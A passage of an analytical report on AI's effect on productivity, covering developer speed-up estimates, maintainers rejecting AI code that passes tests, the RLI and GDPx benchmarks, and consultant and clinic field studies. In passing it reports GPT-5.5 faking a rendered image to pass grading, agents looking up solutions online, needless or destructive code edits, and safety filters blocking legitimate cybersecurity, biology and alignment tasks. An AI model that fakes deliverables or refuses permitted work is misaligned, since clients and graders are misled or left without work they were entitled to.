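Giving everyone the same task also loses the main strength of the earlier trials, which was that developers worked on issues from projects they knew well. Speeding up a script is convenient for researchers because a program can time the result, but a model that is very good at this may help less with a change whose success depends on what the project's other maintainers want. METR published the pilot as a research note, which goes through less review than its main reports.

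### Developer speed-up in late 2026

AI probably speeds up most developers on the tasks they choose to give it, but the size of the gain over a whole working week is uncertain. METR's second trial is its most direct evidence on newer tools, but it used tools from late 2025 and missed some of the work developers most wanted to use AI for. The pilot used a newer model but had no comparison group working without AI.

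The two results can be combined only roughly. Returning developers took 18% less time with AI, which makes them 1.22 times as fast, and multiplying this by 1.8 gives 2.2. Given the confidence interval for the returning developers alone, the product could be anywhere from about 1.7 to 2.9. The calculation also assumes that Opus 4.6 helps as much as the tools in the second trial did, and that Fable 5's advantage on one script applies to ordinary programming.

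Thomas Kwa of METR reached a similar figure for researchers at Anthropic by a different route. The company had reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa used a standard economic formula in which a researcher's output depends on code and on everything else, such as reading and planning experiments. If code increases by a factor M, the rest stays the same and coding used to take a share β of the researcher's time, output increases by

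M^β.

With M = 8 and β = 0.5, this gives 2.8. Kwa's central estimate is lower, about 2.5, because AI probably speeds up important code less than trivial code. The result depends on how much of the extra code is useful. A rough estimate based on METR's first trial is that the same function now takes 1.83 times as many lines. If that is right, his range falls to 1.84–2.08. Other researchers at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

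These estimates are all near two, but their agreement is weak evidence because each depends on an untested assumption and they cover different people and kinds of work. The gains also vary within a job. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents succeeded without help in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run its models. These are the company's own figures and don't measure how long the work took, but they suggest that two developers at the same company could have very different speed-ups.

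A company's overall progress is even harder to attribute to AI. According to extracts in thezvi's newsletter post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' capabilities at around twice the earlier rate, probably mostly because of AI. But in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

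## Maintainers' judgement of code that passes its tests

An AI agent's pass rate on automatic tests doesn't show how much work its code changes still need before a project can use them. METR checked the same AI-written changes with both tests and human reviewers. In a small study in 2025, none of the changes that passed the tests was ready to use. In a larger study in 2026, software maintainers accepted roughly 39% of the AI changes that had passed, compared with 68% of changes written by humans.

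### Eighteen issues from the 2025 trial

METR's *Research Update* (2025) used 18 issues from two repositories in its trial with experienced developers. Fifteen came from stdlib, the JavaScript library, and three from Hypothesis, a Python library that generates test inputs for other programs. The developers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours on each issue, and 1.3 hours on average.

An agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted the issues on its own. METR ran the tests that the human developer had written for each issue. The agent never saw these tests, so it couldn't write code just to satisfy them. METR excluded several runs in which the agent found the human's solution on GitHub.

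The agent passed all the tests in 38% of runs, with a confidence interval from 19% to 57%. METR's staff then reviewed one change for each of 15 issues. They judged that the project could not merge any of them, meaning add them to the main version of the software, without substantial extra work. Four of the 15 had passed every test. The table shows how many changes had each kind of defect.

| Defect | Changes that failed the tests (11) | Changes that passed the tests (4) |
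|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests for the new code | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting, style or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems, such as long-winded or fragile code | 64% | 50% |

All 15 changes had at least three of these defects. Apart from errors in core function, the defects were about as common in changes that passed the tests as in those that failed.

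Four passing changes are too few to estimate how often such changes are mergeable. Even if half of all passing changes were mergeable, METR would have had about a one in 16 chance of finding none among four. The reviewers also weren't the projects' maintainers, and they knew an AI had written the code. Both projects have stricter standards than most software projects, so the same agent might do better elsewhere.

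### Correct today and awkward later

A test checks something that somebody thought to check. A maintainer also considers what will happen when someone changes the code next year.

In one stdlib issue, the agent had to write a function that cuts out part of a text without splitting an emoji, which a computer may store as several characters. Its function passed all 26 tests, but the agent had written its own code for counting the emoji, although stdlib already had a function that did this. Tests of the function's current behavior can't detect this duplication, but if the maintainers later correct the counting, they will have to do so in two places.

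*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes a similar case in a C++ project. The task was to write one function for printing warnings and use it throughout the program. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function only for the first line and sent the rest directly to the error output. Users see the same text, but if a maintainer later changes the function to save warnings in a file, the file will contain only the first line of each multi-line warning.

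An agent whose training rewards only passed tests has no reason to avoid either mistake.

### Four maintainers and 95 issues

In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), real maintainers reviewed the pull requests (PRs). The study used SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 issues from 12 open-source Python projects. Each issue comes with tests based on the human change that resolved it.

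METR recruited four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written changes covering 95 issues. The changes came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025: Claude 3.5, 3.7 and 4.5 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.

The maintainers reviewed the changes on GitHub, much as they would at work. They either accepted each change or asked for corrections, and gave their main reason. METR didn't tell them who or what had written each change. This matters because maintainers sometimes close a pull request just for looking AI-generated, as *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) documents.

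These reviews differed from normal ones in two ways. The projects' automatic checks didn't work on the old versions of the code, so the maintainers had to rely on reading it. METR also asked them to ignore missing tests, which helped the AI because all four passing changes in the 2025 study were missing tests.

METR included 47 of the original human changes to find out how strict the maintainers were. The projects had merged all 47, but the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. Some of the rejections probably reflect differences of taste between maintainers, and the projects' standards may also have changed since.

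METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. If maintainers would accept a model's changes on 34% of issues, its adjusted score is 50%. METR assumed that maintainers would reject any change that had failed the tests. When it had maintainers review failed changes on 27 issues, they found a valid change for only one issue.

Adjusted acceptance was on average 24 percentage points below the models' test pass rate. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. These two figures imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of issues and that maintainers accepted their changes on about 23%, or 33% after adjustment. The maintainers therefore accepted about 39% of the changes that had passed.

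The 68% is uncertain because it comes from only 47 changes. The true rate could plausibly be between 55% and 81%, which would put the adjusted gap between about 16 and 30 points. METR's published intervals leave out this uncertainty, but there is a substantial gap even at the low end of that range.

The comparison with humans is less fair because the human changes had been reviewed and corrected before the projects merged them, while the agents had one attempt and no feedback from reviewers. A maintainer might also have recognised an old change from their own project.

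### A large gap with an uncertain trend

Adjusted acceptance rose about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, which would mean the gap between them is growing. But the standard error is 5.5 points, so the difference could be due to chance. When METR left out GPT-5 and kept only models that had been the best available at release, the difference fell to 4 points a year, with a standard error of 12. The gap grew over time for Sphinx and pytest but not for scikit-learn.

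The maintainers' reasons for rejecting changes show progress that is not visible in the acceptance rates. Maintainers accepted Claude Opus 4's changes little more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but more of its rejected changes passed the tests and fell short only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on code quality. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than the Anthropic models'.

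METR also converted the results into time horizons, the task length (in human working time) at which a model succeeds half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was about 50 minutes based on the tests and eight minutes based on the maintainers' judgements. These values are rough because most SWE-bench tasks have similar lengths, but the large gap helps explain how developers could lose time with models that passed the tests on about half of SWE-bench issues.

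### Mistakes by tests and by reviewers

Better tests could catch some of the faulty changes. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) tried this on another set of programming tasks. The researchers had AI models look for inputs that would produce wrong results from changes that had passed the tests, then turned these inputs into new tests. The new tests rejected 264 of 484 faulty changes (55%).

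Stricter tests can also reject correct work. According to OpenAI, tests from a pull request can be too strict because developers write them to check one specific change. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) looked at 90 changes to Django, a Python web framework, that had passed their SWE-bench tests. A stricter set of tests rejected 60 of them, but on closer inspection eight of the 60 were correct. For seven of those eight, the stricter tests required a detail that the issue had not mentioned, such as the name of a helper function. Three of the 30 changes that passed the stricter tests were wrong on an input that no test covered.

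Reviewers also miss faults. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Merged, Not Measured*, reran 30 changes that agents had written to make software faster and that maintainers had merged. Eighteen delivered the claimed improvement, three delivered less, and nine brought no significant gain or made things worse. Fourteen of the 30 changed the software's behaviour on inputs that no test covered. A maintainer can spot duplicated code by reading it, but has to run the program to measure its speed.

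Merge rates from everyday GitHub use are even weaker evidence of quality, because people often don't review the code. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Duma et al., 2026) found no record of human review for 61.4% of agents' pull requests.

### Newer models and written merge standards

By mid-November 2026, METR's *Notes* listed no repeat of the maintainer study with newer models. The closest substitute is FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. More than 20 maintainers helped create its 150 tasks and spent over 40 hours on each task. They wrote down what they would require before merging a change.

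Some of these criteria are blockers, such as correct behaviour or leaving unrelated files alone, and a change that fails any blocker scores zero. Failing other criteria, such as readability, only lowers the score. Programs check the criteria they can, and an AI model judges the rest. One check runs the agent's own tests on the original code, where they should fail, because a test that passes while the bug is still present can't detect it.

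Lu and colleagues report that the best model in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 34.3% on the 100 hardest tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had reached 54.6% on version 1.1 of the 100-task set, according to LLM Reference's *FrontierCode 1.1 Main*. Scores from the two versions may not be fully comparable. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes that version 1.1 gives zero to runs that looked up solutions online. Cognition has since released version 2.0.

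These scores suggest that newer models meet maintainers' standards more often than the models in METR's study did. They aren't acceptance rates, though, because they include partial credit for quality and maintainers don't review the individual changes.

### What review comments could fix

Neither of METR's studies sent the reviewers' comments back to the agent. When a human contributor's pull request lacks documentation, a reviewer points this out and the contributor adds it. An agent could probably do the same, so a rejected first attempt may be weak evidence of what the agent can achieve after review. METR accepts this point and doesn't claim that its results show a fundamental limit on what agents can do.

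Evidence from real projects partly supports the objection. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) compared GitHub pull requests written with agents to those written by humans, and found no significant difference in how much revision they needed, measured by commits, lines and files. Documentation accounted for 29% of the revisions to the agents' pull requests. But people had chosen which of the agents' changes to submit, and may have discarded the worst ones.

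Specific feedback also seems to work better than asking an agent to look again. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) gave agents five correct changes and asked them to review and fix the code. Working alone, Claude Sonnet 5.5 made unnecessary edits in all 25 runs. Fable 5.1 did so in 20 and deleted the new feature in the other five. When the agents could consult an automatic checker, which found nothing to fix, they left the code alone every time.

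Having an agent review its own work can also fail to increase the number of tasks it solves. *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) compared a Claude agent's results on 44 SWE-bench tasks before and after self-review. The agent had solved 33 tasks before review, 32 after an ordinary review, and 33 after a review with special guidance.

Agents may therefore fix many defects once somebody points them out, but a maintainer has to spend time finding them. A better experiment would return the maintainers' comments to the agent, have the same maintainers judge the revised change, and record the time everyone spends. METR suggests a related study comparing how long agents and humans take to produce a finished change.

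### Minutes of repair

Like a win rate, a merge verdict doesn't show how serious a failure is. Repair time can distinguish a missing line of documentation, which takes five minutes to add, from a design that somebody has to throw away. In the 2025 study, METR estimated that a person would need an average of 42 minutes to make one of the agent's changes mergeable. For changes that had passed the tests, the average was 26 minutes and the minimum was 15. The two averages imply about 48 minutes for changes that had failed.

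The human developers took about 78 minutes on average to write the changes from scratch. Under GDPval's formula, they would redo every rejected change from scratch. If 42 minutes of repair is enough instead, the developer saves time as long as writing the prompt and checking the result together take less than 36 minutes.

But these are rough estimates by METR's staff, and nobody made the repairs. Given the slowdown in the 2025 trial, checking and repairing the code may take longer than estimated.

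The type of defect is also a poor guide to repair time. In one Hypothesis issue, the agent's code ignored rules that users had set for generating test data. METR classed this as a failure of core function and estimated that making the change mergeable would take 20 minutes. In a stdlib issue, the core function worked, but the change was poorly formatted and lacked adequate tests and documentation. METR estimated 30 minutes for those repairs. If a reviewer missed these defects, the Hypothesis error could do more harm, because users would get the wrong test data without knowing it. Reviewers would need to record both the repair time and the likely harm.

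The maintainers in the 2026 study also rated how close each change was to being ready to merge. They rated about 85% of the human changes as at least 80% ready. For AI changes that had passed the tests, the share was about 59%, by a rough calculation from METR's averages. This 26-point gap is almost as large as the 29-point gap in acceptance, so small objections alone don't explain why maintainers rejected more of the AI changes.

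## Whole freelance projects and simulated workplaces

GPT-5.5 won or tied 84.9% of its GDPval comparisons. On the Remote Labor Index (RLI), which consists of whole freelance projects, it succeeded 6.3% of the time, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. On GDPx, a set of tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and law, the best model scored 12% in November 2026. The three tests differ in the kind of work they use, how much information they supply and how they define success.

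### Finished projects from freelancers

The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, built the Remote Labor Index (RLI) with Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). The researchers bought completed work from 358 freelancers on Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers. The freelancers had worked an average of 2,341 hours each through the site. They supplied 550 projects and received an average of $41 for each. The researchers added some work from elsewhere, removed projects that were incomplete or unsuitable, and kept 240.

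Each project has a brief, any files needed for the work, and the freelancer's deliverable. In one, a client wants a 3D model of an engagement ring with its emerald-cut stone replaced by a marquise-cut one, plus realistic pictures of the ring in rose and yellow gold. The files are a photograph of the existing ring and a table of its specifications.

The projects took freelancers 28.9 hours on average and earned them $633. The medians are much lower, at 11.5 hours and $200, because a few projects were very large, with the longest taking 450 hours. The freelancers reported these figures themselves, and 16% of projects have no completion time. An average RLI project takes about four times as long as an average GDPval task but is worth less than twice as much, since the freelancers earned roughly $22 an hour and GDPval's professionals about $54.

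Mazeika and colleagues excluded work that requires a team, conversations with the client or months of waiting to see whether it succeeded. Evaluators also had to be able to view each deliverable in a web browser, which ruled out desktop software. These rules favoured visual and audio work, such as animation, product design and music.

The researchers also excluded content writing and related categories because AI could already do many of those projects. This exclusion lowers the scores. The best system at launch completed six of the 240 projects, or 2.5%. If the researchers had added 60 writing projects and that system had completed 50 of them, it would have scored 19%.

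### A brief and no questions

An AI agent receives the brief, the files, a list of formats that the evaluators can open, and instructions to produce the deliverables without asking questions. A freelance jeweller could send the client a sketch before modelling the ring, but the agent has to submit finished work without any feedback from the client.

At launch, agents that operated a computer had one hour per project by default. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, argues that this setup probably understated what the models could do. The agents had little relevant software, and some had to rely on a separate video generator that often got text wrong.

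### The verdict of a reasonable client

Evaluators compare the AI's deliverable with the freelancer's and choose one of three verdicts: a reasonable client would not accept the AI's work, the AI's work satisfies the brief as well as the freelancer's, or it does so and is better overall. The automation rate is the share of projects that receive either of the last two verdicts. Three evaluators judge each project, and the majority decides.

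Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed rubrics, but a design could meet every criterion and still look unprofessional, so they asked evaluators for an overall judgement instead. If the freelancer's work had small flaws, evaluators were expected to overlook similar flaws in the AI's work. Evaluators had up to 20 minutes per project and took 11.4 on average, partly because they could stop as soon as they found a fatal flaw.

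Unlike GDPval's graders, these evaluators knew which deliverable came from the AI, and their training covered common AI mistakes. Both help them find real faults but may make them stricter with AI than with an unknown freelancer.

The evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but almost every deliverable failed. Two evaluators who each accepted a random 3% of deliverables would also agree about 94% of the time. The figure is therefore weak evidence that the evaluators agreed on which deliverables were good enough, even though it is far higher than the 71% between GDPval's experts. When they compared two AI deliverables, they agreed 56.9% of the time, against 33% by chance.

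Other checks give better support for the low launch scores. The researchers re-examined every deliverable that evaluators had accepted. Two of them also reviewed 50 random comparisons and found no AI work that evaluators had wrongly rejected, which makes an error rate above about 6% unlikely. Even at 6%, the top score would have been below 9%.

### From six projects to about 99

The best system in October 2025 was Manus, a commercial AI agent. Its six successful projects were cheaper than average, worth $1,720 in total, or 1.2% of the value of all the projects. Across all the agents, successes included advertisements, logos, interactive charts and sound effects for a video game.

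Evaluators found poor quality in 45.6% of the AI deliverables, missing parts in 35.7%, corrupted or unusable files in 17.6% and inconsistencies in 14.8%. A deliverable could have more than one fault. Some videos lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes, and one house looked different from one view to the next. Many agents couldn't check their own work, especially when that meant watching a video or playing a game.

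Scores have risen quickly since then. The table shows selected results, with the approximate number of projects each percentage represents.

| Model | Published | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | By February 2026 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | Mid-2026 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Mid-2026 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Mid-2026 | 15.8% | 38 |
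| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | 20.8% | 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | November 2026 | 21.3% | 51 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% | 99 |

Anthropic, which developed the top model, published the November figures in *Claude Fable 5.2*. The scores of Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra differ by about one project. Fable 5.2's lead is much too large to be chance, although its score has a 95% interval of roughly 35% to 48% if the projects are treated as a random sample of similar work.

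Hinchcliffe (2026), in *The Looming Labor Cliff*, notes that the top score has doubled roughly every three months but warns against extrapolating the trend. Another doubling would take the score to about 83%, and a second is impossible because it would exceed 100%.

Some of the rise comes from a better setup for the agents. By mid-2026, the Center for AI Safety gave them up to 24 hours, a powerful graphics processor when needed and more than 30 professional applications. A second agent also reviewed each deliverable as a demanding client would and sent it back for changes. Earlier models still did poorly with more time and software, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4% after the first upgrades. Nobody has published a comparison of the same model under the old and new setups, so it is unknown how much of the rise comes from the setup and how much from better models.

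The center also built an automated judge and adjusted it to match the average human verdict on four older systems. The judge then scored newer models too high, giving GPT-5.5 17.9% and Opus 4.8 18.8%, when human graders had given them 6.3% and 8.3%. It still ranked models in nearly the right order. GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom. To catch this, a judge would have had to open the file and inspect the 3D model, which requires skills that the agents lacked.

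### The price of failed attempts

Mazeika and colleagues also estimate how much AI could reduce the price of the whole set of projects, a measure they call autoflation. For each project, they count the freelancer's price or the cost of the cheapest successful AI attempt, whichever is lower. If every AI fails, they count the freelancer's price.

Suppose a client has ten projects that would cost $200 each from a freelancer. An AI can attempt each project for $50, and it succeeds on four. Autoflation is 30%, because four projects now cost $50 each and the other six still cost $200 each. But the client doesn't know beforehand which four will succeed. If she tries the AI on all ten, she pays $500 for the attempts and $1,200 for freelancers, a total of $1,700, so she saves only 15%. If checking each attempt takes $30 worth of her time, she saves nothing.

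This omission hardly mattered at launch, when AI attempts cost an average of $2.34. By mid-2026, the Center for AI Safety allowed up to $50 per project for most models and up to $150 for Fable 5, which is three-quarters of the median freelance price. These are limits rather than average costs, but failed attempts are no longer almost free.

### Eleven fields and a file system to search

Unlike RLI, which supplies everything a project needs, GDPx makes agents look for what they need. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) announced the test in *GDPx* for SemiAnalysis, which publishes research on chips and AI. They consider GDPval inadequate for current models because OpenAI designed it before agents were in common use.

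They also reject GDPval's practice of choosing occupations by share of GDP. They expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few sectors, so they chose 11 fields: chip design, cybersecurity, biology, finance, law, quantitative trading, hardware design, materials science, software engineering, AI alignment, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI. They left out real estate, the largest sector in GDPval's selection.

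GDPx puts the agent in a simulated file system, where it has to find the relevant documents itself. Brand and Burnham describe a task from APEX-Agents, an older test from the company Mercor, that shows why this is harder. A lawyer must decide whether information exposed in a data breach counts as personal data under European law. The files contain details of the breach and articles about the law, but also papers for another client and privacy laws from outside Europe, and an agent would give bad advice if it relied on the wrong ones, even if it reasoned well.

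SemiAnalysis' *GDPx* leaderboard lists 206 tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 12.0%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 10.9% and GPT-6 Astra with 9.6%. Each field has only about 19 tasks on average, so small differences within a field mean little.

Fourteen data companies supplied the tasks, and SemiAnalysis names them on the leaderboard. They have the specialist knowledge the tasks require, but companies that sell training data to AI developers also benefit when models do poorly on a prominent test in their field. A developer could then buy similar tasks and train its models on them, which could raise their scores more than it improves their work on the job.

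Safety filters, which block requests that look dangerous, also lowered some scores. Kan and colleagues report that the filters sometimes blocked requests in cybersecurity, biology and alignment, which reduced the overall results of Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Gemini 4 Carbon did best in biology, probably because its filters are weaker. A refusal counts as a failure for a biologist choosing a model, but it is poor evidence that the model couldn't have done the work.

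### Zeros in finance and law

Nearly every model scored zero in finance and law. But GPT-5.5 did well on GDPval, which includes legal work, and Claude Opus 4.6 had already scored 30% on APEX-Agents, whose tasks come from investment banking, management consulting and corporate law.

The scoring rule may explain much of the difference. GDPx gives a yes-or-no verdict on some tasks and partial credit on others. Suppose a contract review has 50 criteria and a model has a 90% chance of meeting each one. With partial credit, it would score about 90%. If it had to meet all 50 and its errors were independent, it would pass about 0.5% of the time. Exact zeros from so many models suggest an all-or-nothing rule, because a model that found the right documents would usually earn a few points under partial credit.

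An all-or-nothing rule can be fair. A contract with 49 sound clauses and one that exposes the client to unlimited liability is a bad contract. But the rule makes sense only if every criterion matters as much as that clause, so it doesn't suit a rubric that also checks for minor things like a missing heading.

The tasks were also meant to be hard. Kan and colleagues discuss what it takes to write a task that leading models solve less than 20% of the time. Models will score low on such tasks even in a field where AI handles most of the everyday work. The zeros therefore show that models fail these particular tasks, but not what share of a lawyer's or banker's work they could do. Publishing the share of criteria that each model met would show whether the failures were narrow or complete.

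### Preferred, accepted or correct on every point

The table compares the three tests.

| | GDPval | RLI | GDPx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task length | 6.7 hours on average | 28.9 hours on average | Chosen for difficulty |
| Supplied context | Full request and files | Full brief and files | A file system to search |
| Standard of success | At least as good as one expert's work | As good as the freelancer's and acceptable to a client | Meets set criteria |
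| Work covered | 44 mainly digital occupations | 23 categories of freelance work, largely visual and audio | 11 fields chosen for their value to AI companies |

The standard alone can change a score greatly. Suppose an AI and an analyst each write ten sales reports, and evaluators judge the AI's reports in three ways:

| AI reports | Preferred to the analyst's? | Acceptable to the client? | Meets all 20 criteria? |
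|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | No | No | No |

The reports have a 70% win rate and a 30% acceptance rate, and only 10% meet every criterion. In the four cases where graders preferred a report that the client would reject, the analyst's version was worse, which can easily happen with first drafts. In METR's 2026 study, maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes that their projects had previously merged.

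Acceptance can also be the easier standard. GPT-5 won or tied only 39% of its GDPval comparisons, but roughly 82% of its deliverables were at least passable if we also count the losing ones that other experts rated better than "bad". Yet GPT-5 completed only 1.7% of RLI projects. RLI requires more than passable work, since the AI has to match a deliverable that a client had usually already paid for, but this higher standard is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

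Task length doesn't explain the gap well either. GDPval's win rates fell as tasks got longer, but the Center for AI Safety found that success on RLI stayed flat or rose slightly with project length. A model can fail to transcribe music that a professional could transcribe quickly, yet it may finish in minutes coding work that would take a professional hours. Missing context also doesn't explain the gap, because both tests supply what the work requires.

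The most likely reason for the gap is the kind of work. GDPval consists largely of research and writing, where AI models are strong, while RLI removed most writing and kept animation, 3D models and sound. The weak early setup probably widened the gap. For GDPx, missing context may matter more, since even GPT-5 did worse on GDPval when researchers shortened the requests.

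## Field studies of consultants, clinicians and software firms

RLI and GDPx test AI agents that work alone. Researchers in consulting, medicine and software have compared the work of people with and without AI, and their conclusions depend heavily on what they measured. In one experiment, graders gave consultants' memos higher marks for coherence when AI helped write them, even if the recommendation was wrong. In Kenyan clinics, physicians who read clinicians' notes found fewer errors when the clinicians had AI, but a later trial found no clear effect on patients. Software firms that adopted AI agents produced more code but did not clearly finish more work.

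### Eighteen questions about a shoe

Dell'Acqua and colleagues' *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* describes an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) in May and June 2023. The researchers first measured the consultants' skill on a task done without AI, then randomly assigned each one to do a second task without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short course on writing prompts. The consultants had reason to try hard, because the bottom 5% lost a credit towards their annual bonus and supervisors heard who was in the top fifth.

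About half the consultants had to develop a new shoe. They had 90 minutes to answer 18 questions, for which they wrote product ideas, a breakdown of the market and a press release, among other things. The others advised a fictional clothing company on which of its brands to invest in. The table shows the average results for both tasks.

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe: grade out of 10 | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
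| Shoe: questions answered | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Shoe: minutes to reach the last question | 84 | 61 | 65 |
| Brands: correct recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60.0% |
| Brands: grade for coherence out of 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |
| Brands: minutes spent | 38 | 31 | 26 |

On the shoe task, AI made the consultants faster and their answers better. Three business students graded each answer without knowing whether the consultant had used AI. Dell'Acqua and colleagues report that AI raised grades by 30% to 34%, but a percentage gain on a ten-point scale depends on how strict the graders are. When GPT-4 graded the same answers, the consultants without AI averaged 7.1. The gain in points was similar, but it came to only 17% to 19%.

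Specialists in shoe design who graded the answers to all 18 questions found a slightly larger gain from AI than the business students did. When the specialists judged the creativity of individual shoe ideas, the gain was smaller, at about half a point.

Consultants who scored in the bottom half on the first task improved more with AI than those in the top half. AI may help weaker consultants more, but some of this difference may be regression to the mean, because people who do unusually badly once tend to do better the next time.

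The researchers had tested the shoe questions beforehand to make sure GPT-4 could answer them well. The gains therefore apply to work people already know AI can do, not to the average consulting project.

### A task that GPT-4 would get wrong

The researchers wanted the other task to be one that consultants could solve but GPT-4 could not. It involved an invented company, Kleding, that sells men's, women's and children's clothes under separate brands. Each consultant had to write its chief executive a memo of 500 to 750 words recommending one brand to invest in. The consultants had notes from interviews with people at the company and a spreadsheet of each brand's financial results.

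The spreadsheet appeared to contain everything necessary, but details in the interviews changed how a careful reader should interpret the figures. The researchers tested and revised the task several times before the experiment to make sure that GPT-4 would come to the wrong conclusion even when it received the instructions, the spreadsheet and the interviews.

AI more than doubled the share of wrong recommendations, from about 16% to 35% for the two AI groups combined. In the abstract, consultants with AI are described as "19% less likely" to be correct, but the fall was 19 percentage points, or about 23% of the original rate. The consultants who had taken the course did worst, perhaps because it made them trust GPT-4 more, but the difference between the two AI groups could be due to chance. Dell'Acqua told the MIT Sloan School of Management that people would "kind of switch off their brains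 and follow what AI recommends". The shorter working times fit this explanation.

Other BCG consultants and business students, who didn't know which brand was correct, graded how clear, persuasive and coherent the memos were. They gave higher grades to the memos written with AI, whether or not the recommendation was right. Among consultants who chose the wrong brand, those without AI averaged 5.3, and AI raised the grade by about 1.4 to 1.8 points. A wrong memo written with AI scored around 7, while a correct memo written without AI scored 6, so a chief executive who went by the quality of the argument could easily follow the worse advice. These figures are rough, since only 105 consultants chose the wrong brand.

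The experiment can't show how often consultants face problems like this, because the researchers built this one on purpose. If one consulting case in 20 were like it, using AI would add about one wrong recommendation per 100 cases. Some firms would accept that for faster work, while others would lose more from one bad investment than they saved on all the other cases.

These results describe GPT-4 in 2023. A current model might well notice the details in the interviews, so the size of the fall is weak evidence about consultants who use AI today. But newer models still make some mistakes, and a reader who doesn't know the right answer still has to judge the argument. In newer studies in clinics, experts also grade work done with and without AI, and researchers compare the grades with evidence from the patients.

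### An AI safety check in Nairobi

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, Kenya. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. In early 2025, Penda gave half of these officers AI Consult, a tool that checks their work as they fill in a patient's electronic record.

Whenever the clinician finishes a section of the record, such as the diagnosis or the list of medicines, OpenAI's GPT-4o reviews the record so far and returns a colour. Green means no concern, and yellow marks advice that the clinician can open or ignore. Red produces a warning that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, though the clinician still makes every final decision. In one case, a red warning led a clinician to remove an unnecessary antibiotic.

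Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied nearly 40,000 patient visits, comparing those handled by 57 clinicians who had the tool with those handled by 49 who didn't. Penda had randomly assigned the clinicians to the two groups within each of its 15 clinics in Nairobi. Then 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, read the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing that the study was about AI. They rated each part of the visit from 1 to 5, and a rating of 1 or 2 counted as an error.

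OpenAI funded the study, selected the physicians and took part in the analysis and reporting. Seven of the 18 authors worked there. The company stood to gain from a good result, but blinding the physicians made it harder for this to affect their ratings.

The table shows approximate error rates, calculated from the published reductions, for the main part of the study in March and April. The last column gives the reduction during the first month.

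| Type of error | Without AI | With AI | Reduction | Reduction in first month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% | 17% |
| Tests ordered | 35% | 31% | 10% | 14% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% | 6% |
| Treatment | 57% | 50% | 13% | 4% |

AI prevented a diagnostic error in about one visit in 18 and a treatment error in about one in 14. The confidence interval for the 13% reduction in treatment errors runs from 7% to 18%. Adjusting for differences between clinicians, clinics and patients lowered the reduction in history and examination errors to 25% but barely changed the other figures.

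The physicians still found treatment errors in half the visits that used AI. Some of these may reflect differences of opinion, because two physicians often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, was between 0.22 and 0.29 for the four types of error. This disagreement doesn't explain the improvement, because random mistakes by the physicians would normally make a real difference look smaller.

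A preference for fuller notes could explain some of the improvement. By the end of the study, clinicians with the tool wrote about 600 characters per visit, compared with 490 for the others. A physician who reads that a child had no rash knows that the clinician checked, but if the note doesn't mention a rash, the physician can't tell whether the clinician forgot to look or only forgot to write it down. Some of the improvement in history and examination, the largest of the four, may therefore reflect more complete notes rather than better care.

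The visits were also graded by AI models, whose grades showed a larger benefit than the physicians' did. Treatment errors fell by 22% according to GPT-4.1's grades and by 19% according to those of o3, another OpenAI model. Korom and colleagues suggest this may be because the clinicians had already revised their notes in response to a similar model. Both models' grades agreed with the physicians' at least as well as the physicians' agreed with each other on whether the history contained an error, so good agreement with experts doesn't guarantee that an automated grader will measure an improvement correctly.

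### Getting clinicians to use the tool

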